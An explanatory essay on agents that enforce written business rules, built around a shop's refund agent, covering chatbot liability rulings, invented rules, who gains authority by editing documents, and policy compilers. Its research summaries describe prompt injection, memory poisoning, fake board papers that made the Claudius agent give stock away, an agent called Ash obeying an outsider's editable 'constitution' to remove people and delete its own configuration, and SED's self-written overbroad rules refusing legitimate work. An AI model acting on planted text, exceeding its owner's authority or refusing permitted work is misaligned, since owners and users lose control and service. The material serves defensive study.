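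A Chinese case ended differently after a general-purpose chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer. According to City News Service, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI can't make a legally binding declaration, so the promise was not an offer. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG writes that Chinese courts now ask whether the developer was at fault, and that the January 2026 judgment is final. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Aesthetify's chatbot answered questions about Aesthetify, while the Chinese developer's chatbot described a university that wasn't the developer's own.

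According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), no US court appeared to have decided a similar case by June 2026. California law already bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

These court cases all concern statements. If the shop's agent pays $350 under an invented permission, the customer already has the money, and none of the decisions settles whether the shop can get it back or make its software supplier pay. Regulators have started to address actions as well. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the CMA, the British consumer regulator, mentions agents that process refunds. The CMA holds a business responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent, and fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide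 turnover.

### How often models make rules up

The most detailed recent figures come from Stoianov and colleagues, who tested support agents on 500 conversations that an older bot had passed to a person. Across the eight agents in their main comparison, a judge model flagged between 8.6 and 68.6 percent of written answers, depending on the agent's model and training, including 17.5 percent for GPT-5.5. Answers could be flagged for unsupported claims, distorted evidence or breaches of the rules for replies, so an invented rule was only one of several possible reasons.

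Supplying the right documents hardly changed these rates. With the whole knowledge base in its context, GPT-5.5 still had 17.1 percent of its answers flagged. When the researchers replaced the best agent's search results with the correct passages, its rate on conversations that depended on the documents fell only from 8.3 to 8.2 percent.

Training made a much larger difference. In a separate comparison of training rewards, the judge flagged 76.7 percent of a model's answers when researchers rewarded the model only for including what human staff had told customers. When they rewarded it only for claims that its own search results supported, the judge flagged 24.8 percent, but the answers met the customer's need less often. The best agent's reward combined the two aims, with more weight on supported claims, and added penalties for breaking the reply rules. In live conversations, human assessors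 found unsupported claims in 0.6 percent of that agent's answers.

There is less evidence about what models do when the text has no answer. In *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025), people asked a model about websites' privacy policies. The software captured only part of four policies, which led to 13 incomplete answers. In those, the model made only general statements and did not invent the missing details. Five of the 368 answers in total contained hallucinations, including details of an audit that the policy didn't mention.

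That result is encouraging but small, and a chat about one privacy policy puts less pressure on a model than a customer who wants money does. Neither study measured tool calls made under invented rules, and the agents Stoianov and colleagues tested could only look things up.

### Checking quotations against the store

The shop could require its agent to attach a quotation to every refund and name the page it comes from. A program outside the model would search the current version of that page for those exact words and block the tool call if it didn't find them. KnownLieBench uses the same technique in its grading. A model judges whether an agent lied, but the lie counts only if a program can match the judge's quotation to a line the agent wrote.

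This check would stop a payment based on an invented rule or one carried over from another shop. It would also catch superseded rules if the program can tell current pages from old ones. A link is a much weaker safeguard. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, contradicted the correct page in the same answer that linked to it.

A stretched rule passes the check because its quotation is real. So do several other mistakes:

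| Genuine quotation | What the agent does | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Support may refund up to $200" | Refunds a $60 vase from the clearance sale | Another page forbids refunds on clearance goods |
| "except for goods damaged in transit" | Refunds $350 for a lamp that the customer dropped | The exception doesn't fit the facts |
| "Larger refunds need a manager's approval" | Refuses a refund for a lamp that broke in the van | The quotation stops just before the exception |

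In the notation used for Cedar, an action needs at least one matching permission (*P* ≠ ∅) and no matching prohibition (*F* = ∅). If *D* is all the text in the store and *q* is the quotation, the program tests only whether

*q* ∈ *D*

A genuine quotation *q* may be a permission that doesn't match the case, and it doesn't show whether *F* is empty. Even a quotation that applies is only as reliable as the page it comes from. Stoianov and colleagues make the same point about their own checks, which establish that a source supports a claim but not that the source is correct or complete.

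If no page permits a refund, default deny requires the agent to refuse, but it has no passage to quote. The agent should tell the customer that it found no rule allowing the refund. If it claims that the shop forbids the refund, it has invented a prohibition.

Telling the agent to refuse when its search finds nothing may not be enough, because search software usually returns its highest-ranked passages even when none is relevant. The model has to recognize, for example, that a refund page doesn't answer a question about time limits. Caution can also make the agent less helpful. When GPT-5.5 had to review its own drafts for unsupported claims, the share of flagged answers fell from 17.5 to 15.8 percent, but the share of responses that met the customer's need also fell, from 86.0 to 82.9 percent.

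Passing the case to a person partly avoids that drawback. The best agent in the study by Stoianov and colleagues could answer, ask a question or hand over the conversation. In an eight-day trial, 80.8 percent of its conversations closed without a human operator, compared with 63.3 percent for the older bot. Assessors found critical errors in 0.7 percent of the agent's conversations that they reviewed. Some closed conversations may leave the problem unsolved, but the share of customers who came back within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1 to 28.9 percent.

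A person can also supply the missing rule. Stoianov and colleagues used the claims they couldn't verify to find gaps in the knowledge base, and editors then filled some of those gaps. When the shop's agent refers the customer who wants to return a lamp after seven weeks to the manager, the manager can decide the case and add a time limit to the refund page, so that the next agent to get the question can quote it.

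## Who gains authority by being able to edit the documents?

When the manager adds a 30-day limit to the shop's refund page, the agent can start refusing late returns in its next conversation. Anyone else who can change what the agent reads has the same kind of power, even if the shop never meant them to have it. This is effective authority, the power to change what an agent does, whether or not anyone granted it.

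The argument has four steps:

1. The agent issues a refund if the rules in its context seem to permit it.
2. Software fills that context with passages from the document store.
3. Some people can change the documents or affect which passages the software selects.
4. Those people can therefore make the agent issue refunds that it would otherwise refuse.

Step 1 is the most doubtful, because agents often overlook or misapply the rules they retrieve. But it will hold more often as agents improve, and the best score on HANDBOOK.md, the test of office agents, has more than doubled since June 2026. An agent that follows a handbook more faithfully will also follow a sentence that someone added without permission, unless it gets better at checking where the sentence came from.

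### Four editors on paper, 400 in practice

Suppose only the support manager and three team leads may edit the refund page. The manager thinks these four people set refund policy, but the agent searches the whole wiki, and all 400 employees can edit some part of it. If a warehouse worker creates a page about damaged lamps that allows refunds up to $2,000, the search may return it alongside the refund page or above it. Restricting who can edit the refund page doesn't prevent this, because the worker never has to edit that page.

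Let *E*(*d*) be the people who can edit document *d*, and let *C* be all the documents that a search about refunds could return. The people who can put a refund rule in front of the agent are

⋃ *E*(*d*), taken over every *d* in *C*

The shop let only four people edit the refund page. But employees can write about refunds on any wiki page, and the agent may take its rules from any of them. As a result, all 400 people who can edit at least one page could change the agent's refund rules.

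Other people can change the agent's decisions without writing a word on the wiki:

| Who | What they can change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Search administrators | The ranking, or how many passages the search returns | The page that forbids refunds on clearance goods drops out of the results |
| Editors of linked documents | The definition of a term that the refund page uses | "Damaged in transit" now covers damage after delivery |
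| A supplier | Return terms that the shop imports into its wiki every night | The agent treats the supplier's promise as the shop's own |
| Anyone who can delete or archive pages | Which prohibitions still exist | The agent pays refunds that a deleted page prohibited |
| The model's developer | How the model reads the same words | A new version applies an exception more generously |

Deleting a prohibition has the same effect as granting permission. The same is true when the agent's search misses a prohibition. An employee who archives old wiki pages to tidy up may therefore grant the agent several permissions without reading the prohibitions on them.

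Coding agents have a similar problem. The nearest AGENTS.md file takes precedence, so a programmer who can edit only one folder can override the whole project's rules in that folder.

Suppose one of the four official editors changes the refund limit from $200 to $2,000. Customers request 30 refunds a week between those amounts, averaging $500 each. The agent used to send most of these to a manager, but it can now pay all of them, $15,000 a week, without asking anyone. Managers would have approved many of the requests, so some of that money would have been paid anyway. The agent also no longer has a reason to ask how a $350 lamp broke, since the refund is within the limit either way.

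If the shop had put its rules into Cedar, the edit would not affect payments, because R1 would still contain 200. A human support team would follow the wiki, but someone who remembered last week's limit might ask whether the new number was a typo. An agent that doesn't remember earlier conversations has no old number to compare it with.

**Degrees of authority.** The 400 employees don't all have equal power, because the search may not return a stray page and the agent may prefer the official one. A person's effective authority over an action can be measured as the largest change in the action's probability that the person can cause:

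authority(*p*) = max |Pr(action after edit *e*) − Pr(action without it)|, over all edits *e* that *p* can make

Suppose the search returns the warehouse worker's page in 30 percent of conversations about lamps, and the agent follows it in half of those. If the agent would otherwise always refuse, the worker's authority over such refunds is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A friend of the worker who made the same request in five independent conversations would have about a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of succeeding at least once.

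### A changed rule looks like ordinary work

In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a customer's email might contain a command addressed to the shop's agent. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls the underlying weakness "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to separate instructions from data. For emails, defenders can at least state a clear principle that a customer's message provides information and never sets the agent's rules.

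The refund page has no such boundary, because the shop wants the agent to follow the page's instructions. A filter that removed every instruction would remove the real rule along with any false one.

The content of an edit is also a poor guide to whether it was authorized. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on testing the configurations of personal agents, includes instructions for a subsidiary agent that edits AGENTS.md, which the paper calls "the agent's rulebook". The subsidiary agent must flag changes that appear designed to weaken safety rules or that expand outside access without justification. This might catch a sentence that removes all approval requirements. But a limit of $2,000 is plausible for a shop, and the sentence is identical whether the manager or a fraudster raised the limit. To tell the difference, a reviewer needs to know who made the edit and whether that person had the right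 to make it.

Many harmful edits will come from honest employees. Someone in marketing may draft a holiday offer with generous refunds and leave it on the wiki before anyone approves it. A trainer may write an exercise that asks new staff to spot a wrong refund limit. Colleagues would recognize a draft or an exercise from its setting, but search software may return only the passage that contains the number. Looking for suspicious people or wording won't help, because these employees aren't attacking the shop.

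### How rights spread

Computer scientists began studying the spread of permissions half a century ago. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, used an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a person or program), a column for each object, and the subject's rights in the cells. A simplified matrix for the shop looks like this:

| | Refund page | Other wiki pages | Payment system |
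|---|---|---|---|
| Four official editors | read, edit | read, edit | none |
| 396 other employees | read | read, edit | none |
| Agent | read | read | refund |

In the matrix, only the agent can issue refunds. But the matrix describes a single moment, and Harrison and colleagues wanted to know how it could change. In their model, a command changes the matrix. It first tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs basic operations such as adding or deleting a right or creating a new subject or object. A typical command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

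A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that didn't have it. A starting matrix is safe for the right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Harrison and colleagues advise leaving trusted subjects out of the test. Otherwise, the matrix would usually count as unsafe because an owner can choose to share a file.

Connecting an obedient agent to the wiki has the same effect as adding this command, which nobody at the shop wrote:

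```
command RELAY(person, page, agent, payments)
  if edit in (person, page) and
     read in (agent, page) and
     refund in (agent, payments)
  then
     enter refund into (person, payments)
end
```

Applying RELAY to every employee and page adds "refund" to the rows of all 400 people. This is the worst case, in which the agent follows whatever it reads.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every protection system and every starting matrix, whether a right is safe. They built a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for a cell of the tape, rights in the matrix record the symbols and the machine's current state, and commands carry out the machine's moves. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine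 reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every machine, so none can decide safety for every protection system.

The shop can still check its own permissions. RELAY only adds rights and never creates anything, so a program can apply it repeatedly until the matrix stops changing. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, although they considered such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li report two errors in the 1976 paper, one in its proof about how hard this restricted problem is.

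The undecidability proof relies on a system that can keep creating subjects. If no command can create anything, safety is decidable, but in general it is still as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Agents that create pages, accounts or other agents may therefore make a permission system much harder to analyze than the shop's small matrix.

A more immediate difficulty for the shop is that an agent's decision to follow a page depends on the page's wording and on the model, whereas Harrison and colleagues' commands test for exact rights. A program can list everyone who might have effective authority, but the shop has to test the agent to find out how much each person has.

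**The agent as a confused deputy.** The original confused deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how it ran at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

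Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to indicate which it was using. Its code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. Letting 400 people edit the shop's wiki was similarly harmless until the shop gave a refund tool to an agent that reads it. Those 400 people then gained authority over refunds, although nobody's entry in the access settings had changed.

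Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that identifies an object and authorizes a program to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a token that the user supplied. For the shop, a token for a single order would stop the agent from refunding a different one. The token wouldn't limit the editors' influence in the same way, because the agent decides whether to use it based on reasons they supply.

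**Keeping doubtful text away from important actions.** The Biba integrity model, which dates from the 1970s, restricts the flow of information directly. Each subject and object has an integrity level, which reflects how far people trust it and how much damage an improper change could do. If *i* is the level, the strictest version of the model has two main rules for a subject *s* and an object *o*:

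*s* may read *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≥ *i*(*s*)

*s* may change *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≥ *i*(*o*)

Together, these rules prevent information from moving to a higher level, even through a chain of intermediaries. Suppose the refund page and the payment system have a high level and the rest of the wiki has a low one. An agent that changes payment records must also have a high level, so it is not allowed to read the ordinary wiki pages. The other 396 employees therefore lose their influence over refunds.

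The customer's message also has a low level, so the strict rules would forbid the agent from reading the complaint about the lamp. A variant called the low-water mark lets a subject read anything and then lowers the subject's level to that of the least trusted thing it has read. Under this variant, the agent could read the complaint but could not pay the refund afterward.

Another variant, the ring policy, lets subjects read anything and keep their integrity level, but makes each program responsible for checking what it reads. An agent that searches the whole wiki and issues refunds works much the same way, so its safety depends on its model distinguishing trustworthy passages from untrustworthy ones.

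**The interpreter as lawgiver.** Benjamin Hoadly, Bishop of Bangor, argued that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is "truly the Law-giver", rather than the person who first wrote it. He made the argument in *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, a 1717 sermon before the king, to deny that any church authority could issue binding interpretations of Christ's laws. On his argument, a model that decides what "damaged in transit" means helps make the shop's rules, and so does the company that trains the model.

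Hoadly allowed an exception for lawmakers in ordinary society, who can let others interpret their laws and still remain the lawmakers because they see what happens and can step in. The shop's manager is in that position only if the manager learns how the agent reads the page and can correct that reading. If the agent makes payments for months under a reading the manager never learns about, the policy comes from the model's reading, even though the manager wrote the sentence.

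The sermon opens by saying that words gradually change meaning as many people use them. This can happen quickly on a shared wiki. Employees who update a glossary may widen the meaning of "transit" step by step, while the refund page's history shows no edits.

### A constitution that an outsider could edit

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a shared chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Each agent had an owner who controlled its configuration, but other people could also talk to it.

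One researcher, who did not own an agent called Ash, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for running the chat server. Ash saved a link to the constitution in its memory, but the text was in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added new rules and asked Ash to consult the document. Ash then tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the link with another agent, although the researcher had not asked it to and the constitution contained no such instruction.

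The owner had never given the researcher any administrative rights. Monitoring Ash's memory file would not have revealed the later additions, because the linked text changed while the link stayed the same. The shop takes a similar risk when it imports a supplier's return terms every night.

In another test, an agent refused to follow messages disguised as system commands or official configuration changes. It rejected more than 14 variations of one approach and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Where a rule is stored may therefore matter more than how official it looks. However, the requests in the two tests were different, and Shapira and colleagues did not design them as a controlled comparison. The study consists of individual cases, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

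The agents could also edit their own operating instructions. A researcher tried to impersonate the owner of one agent, Ash, in a shared channel, but Ash noticed that the account was the wrong one. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that attempt and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and accepted new instructions that gave someone else administrative access. Anyone who could convince Ash that they were its owner could therefore get it to change its rules.

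### The fabricated board papers

Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* took control of a small business by giving its agents fake documents. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had installed a vending machine in the newsroom and put an agent called Claudius in charge of ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with customers through a workplace chat. Joanna Stern described the experiment in a *Journal* article that To Vima also carries. The AI Incident Database dates the installation to mid-November 2025 and the article to December 18.

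The first version of Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a journalist told it that it was violating a nonexistent company rule and demanded that it stop charging, Claudius set every price to zero. After about a week, the companies introduced a version based on Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. For a while, Claudius refused to lower prices.

A reporter then gave Claudius a fabricated document that described the business as a public-benefit corporation, along with notes from a board meeting that never happened. According to the notes, the board had suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free again.

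Nobody in this story edited an official document store, so it is only indirect evidence about wikis. The agents apparently had no trustworthy list of directors or company documents to check the papers against. The second agent added little protection because it relied on the first for its information. The papers also took authority away from the agent that was supposed to enforce the rules, and a false page in the shop's wiki could do the same to a manager.

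The experiment probably overstates the danger for an ordinary business today. Nearly 70 journalists had access to the chat, and many were trying to break the system. Anthropic and Andon suggested Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its context filled up. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the model had fewer guardrails than the ones customers use. Both versions are also well behind current models.

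### When the agent is one of the editors

An agent that saves notes for later conversations adds to its own document store. Anyone who talks to the agent may then be able to put a rule there, even without access to the wiki.

Suppose a customer seeking a refund mentions that a manager has waived the approval requirement for their account, and the agent saves a note that refunds for this customer need no approval. The agent has turned the customer's claim into a standing rule. When it rereads its own note days later, there may be no record that the customer was the source.

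Memory poisoning is the deliberate use of this weakness. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which an agent may come to save something:

- It follows an explicit instruction to remember it.
- Its standing instructions tell it to save relevant information, and the model judges that this qualifies.
- It summarizes a conversation when the context fills up or the session ends.
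- It turns a completed task into a procedure for later use.

The attackers in a study by Dash and colleagues had no access to the agent's memory and couldn't impersonate its user. They could only place text in material the agent would read while working, such as webpages, documents and emails. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's intended content ended up in the agent's memory. Attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, succeeded 50.46 percent of the time on average. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit.

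Those attacks were designed to succeed, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real agents have false memories. But a successful write can do lasting damage, because a saved memory can affect many later conversations without further effort from the attacker. Ordinary prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the context. Dash and colleagues found that defenses against prompt injection miss many of these attacks because they look for explicit commands. A false fact or made-up precedent contains no command. For example, a note that a manager waived approval looks like any other customer record.

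### Customers who teach the agent to pay

An agent can also learn a bad rule from genuine experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent whose memory associates refunds with satisfied customers, so it starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one. A shop that lets its agent learn from customer ratings gives customers, who stand to gain from refunds, a say in its refund policy.

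Shao and colleagues tested this tendency in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, they wrote a history of earlier actions and feedback, then gave the agent a new request. In more than 60 percent of the cases, leading models of the time chose what had earned good feedback before, even though it harmed the user or the organization. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible of the seven models and GPT-5 the least. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the result shows how models respond to a misleading record, not how often such records arise.

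In another experiment, a coding agent collected strategy notes from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The agent's model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, refused 99.4 percent of harmful coding requests without the notes and 54.4 percent with them in its context. The share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. With the notes, it neither refused nor successfully carried out the remaining quarter. No attacker had written any of the notes, and the model itself had not changed.

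Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tried to separate the effect of bad memories from that of bad feedback. They gave agents a mixture of correct and misleading memories and asked three related questions in a row, saving each answer as a new memory. In one version, a simulated user also rewarded risky shortcuts and criticized cautious answers. The cases cover seven fields, including customer service, where one risk is that an agent generalizes from past refunds against the company's policy. These are the shares of unsafe answers in the question-and-answer cases:

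| Model | No feedback, round 1 | No feedback, round 3 | Biased feedback, round 1 | Biased feedback, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 91.7% | 87.0% | 94.0% |

The rates were already very high in the first round, because the memories were misleading from the start. Saving more answers without biased feedback made little difference to these four models, while biased feedback raised their rates by four to seven percentage points over the three rounds. The effect was larger in tasks that involved tools, where DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 73.5 to 94.0 percent with biased feedback and from 75.9 to 84.3 percent without it.

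Xie and colleagues also counted answers as unsafe if they failed to warn about a risk, and the models they tested are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The experiment does show why the source of feedback matters. PolicyBank's developers accepted corrections only from a trusted person, but a customer rating comes from someone who may benefit from what the agent learns from it.

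### Security rules that an agent writes for itself

In some agents, a model writes a security rule after a harmful episode and saves it for later conversations. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found that an attacker can use this process to make an agent refuse legitimate work.

In a test of a system called SED in a simulated workplace chat, a prompt injection caused the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly recognized this as harmful, but the rule it wrote was too broad. The rule should have blocked only membership changes that came from untrusted text, but it treated any membership change as suspicious, and the agent began refusing authorized requests to add colleagues.

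In ten runs without this episode, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks. After a single episode, it completed 18 of 50, and every run included at least one wrongful refusal. In a second batch of ten runs, it completed 52 percent. Unrelated tasks were unaffected. SED still blocked the original kind of attack in all 60 trials, so a security test that counted only successful attacks would not have revealed the problem. The rule stayed in memory during later harmless conversations, although its effect weakened.

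The attacker never had access to SED's rules but gained the effective authority to forbid something. This required the initial prompt injection to succeed, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted it, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Five attempts to corrupt SED's learning more directly also failed. In the cases Noor and Jiang tested, making the defense too strict was easier than making it too weak. They cite a similar pattern in another defense, Membrane. At a 20 percent poisoning rate, successful attacks rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 percent, but wrongful refusals rose from 10.8 to 15.4 percent.

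SED sometimes made the same mistake with no attacker involved. The model that judged each episode occasionally labeled legitimate but sensitive work as harmful, and SED then wrote a rule against it. Similarly, after one customer lies about a broken lamp, the shop's agent could save a rule never to refund lamps. It would then turn honest customers away, which a gate can't prevent. Because no employee wrote the rule, the manager might not learn of it until customers complain.

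## Can written rules be translated reliably into code?

An organization can keep its rules in a wiki without giving every editor power over what its agent does. People write the rules in prose, a model translates them into formal rules once, and a policy engine enforces the translation on every tool call. Editing the wiki then doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do until somebody translates the page again. In most recent systems, policy engines accept nearly all the rules that models produce. Models are less reliable at preserving the page's meaning, and no program can fully check whether a translation is faithful.

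### The refund page in five stages

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool developed at Apple that translates prose into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. Its stages are typical, and the shop could use the same ones to translate its refund page into Cedar rules.

The tool first finds the sentences that state who may or may not do what. On the refund page, it would keep the two sentences about refunds and drop, say, a reminder to apologize for delays. It also splits sentences that contain several rules and replaces pronouns, so that each rule makes sense alone. A model then extracts the parts of each rule:

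| Words on the page | Who | Action | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Support may refund up to $200" | Support | Refund | Amount is at most $200 | Permit |
| "Larger refunds need a manager's approval" | Support | Refund | A manager has approved | Permit |
| "except for goods damaged in transit" | Support | Refund | Goods were damaged in transit | Permit |

The third stage writes the formal rules, and here the model has to find a recorded fact for every condition. The amount is easy. For the transit exception, the model might write any of these:

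```
when { resource.damagedInTransit };        // no such field
when { resource.carrierReportedDamage };   // valid
when { resource.customerReportedDamage };  // valid
```

In the fourth stage, software checks the result. Cedar's validator rejects the first version because the shop's order records have no such field, and it accepts the other two. The second version is the R3 that the shop's programmer wrote. The third pays anyone who ticks a box on the complaint form. Automated tests may not reveal the difference, because a model that based the rule on the box will probably also write a test in which a customer ticks the box and gets paid.

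Finally, the shop loads the rules into its policy engine, and the gate starts to apply them.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran their tool on 485 sentences about access to records and other data. It accepted 389 of them as rules and produced working Rego for 371 of those, or 95.3 percent. For each rule, the tool also generated a request that the rule should allow and one that it should deny. The rules passed 82.2 percent of the allow tests and 98.9 percent of the deny tests. The deny result is weaker evidence of correctness because the generated rules deny by default, so even a rule that never permitted anything would pass. The tool also built the tests from the same extracted parts as the rules, so the tests could miss a mistake in extraction that appeared in both.

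### How NOMOS finds rules that cannot work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted what goes wrong when a program enforces a model's translations exactly as they come. NOMOS is a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate for an agent's tool calls. Its developers tested it on the airline and the online shop in τ²-bench, a later version of the customer service test that supplied PolicyBank's tasks. The compiler works in four passes:

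1. PARSE splits the policy document into clauses and records which section each one came from.
2. EXTRACT has a language model turn each clause into candidate rules. It runs five times, and NOMOS later keeps only the rules that most runs produced.
3. RESOLVE compares each candidate with the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

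Only EXTRACT uses a model, which must choose conditions from a fixed list, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and name the tools to block. A person prepares this list for each kind of business and writes the code that evaluates each condition. When Yu and colleagues let the model phrase conditions freely, it sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the cases the policy allowed, a mistake the fixed list eliminated.

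A NOMOS rule is either a "forbidden" rule, which blocks a call while its condition is true, or a "precondition", which blocks a call until its condition is true. When a fact is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through and a precondition blocks it, so the compiler prefers preconditions for approvals. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't get a payment through by saying that the user approved it.

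The online shop's policy requires the agent to establish who the customer is at the start of each conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in. With that rule in force, no conversation could have got anywhere. RESOLVE catches this because a table lists the tools that can make each condition true. If *T* is the set of tools that a rule blocks and *U* is the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, RESOLVE replaces *T* with

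*T* \ *U*

which is *T* without the members of *U*. The refund page could cause the same deadlock. A model might turn "Larger refunds need a manager's approval" into a rule that blocks every tool until a manager approves, including the one that sends the manager the request.

These are the structural defects that NOMOS found:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
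| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for tools that only look things up | 5 | 0 |
| The condition depends on an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and NOMOS can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

Most of the other candidates were duplicates from the five runs. After merging them, NOMOS had 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. None was rejected for naming a tool that didn't exist.

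In a separate run without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better translator reduces the need for such checks but may not remove it. The checks test each rule separately for deadlocks, so they miss cases where two rules each block the tool the other needs.

Other rules run but forbid the wrong thing. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. This rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying recorded conversations of an agent that had no gate. In conversations where that agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Replaying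 old conversations takes little effort, but it can only expose mistakes that affect actions the agent took in them.

### What the gate prevented and what it cost

Yu and colleagues ran a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, as the customer service agent with and without the compiled gate. They counted violations using a separate set of rules written by hand, because the gate would have scored perfectly against its own rules.

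| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: state-changing calls that broke a rule | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail: state-changing calls that broke a rule | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Airline: tasks completed on one attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: tasks completed on one attempt | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The two differences in completed tasks are small enough to be chance. But the gate clearly raised the score on a stricter measure, completing an airline task in all four attempts, from 21.2 to 34.4 percent. When the gate stops an agent from wrongly cancelling a booking, which would fail the task, the agent can still try something else.

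Most violations were changes made without the customer's explicit yes, and their number depends on how strictly one reads that rule. If one yes covers several changes that the agent announced together, the gate still cuts the violation rate from 36.8 to 2.6 percent for the airline agent and from 13.6 to 5.3 percent for the retail agent. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate, but the retail agent made about as many as before, so it didn't become compliant by doing less.

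Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 broke two rules that the compiler never extracted. NOMOS allows any call that no rule blocks, so a sentence that the compiler misses is not enforced. Cedar denies calls by default, so missing a permission such as the transit exception would instead lead to refused refunds.

The gate also blocks legitimate work. Yu and colleagues measured this with AgentDojo, a test in which some of the material an agent reads contains prompt injections. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote and compiled a page of rules for each of its four settings.

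| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Chance could explain the losses in travel and banking, but not the other two. The losses come mainly from rules that let the agent write only to recipients whom the user has named. In banking, the agent may also pay accounts that appear in past transactions. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the gate blocks the payment, as it would if an attacker had planted the number. In the workplace chat, people routinely ask the agent to open a link that a colleague posted, so the rule blocks most of the work along with the attacks.

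In the chat rule, the model had attached a condition about the "recipient" to tools that have no argument of that name, so the rule never blocked calls to those tools. NOMOS repaired this in the compiler by using a broader condition that covers channels, users and links. The stricter rule cut successful attacks in the chat setting from 14.3 percent to zero, but it also cut completed tasks from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. A shop that compiled its refund rules this way would need to measure how many customers it refused as well as the losses it prevented.

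### Other ways to check a translation

VeriGuard, as Yu and colleagues describe it, aims for a stronger guarantee. It expresses the policy as Python code, and each function comes with a contract of the form

{*A*} code {*B*}

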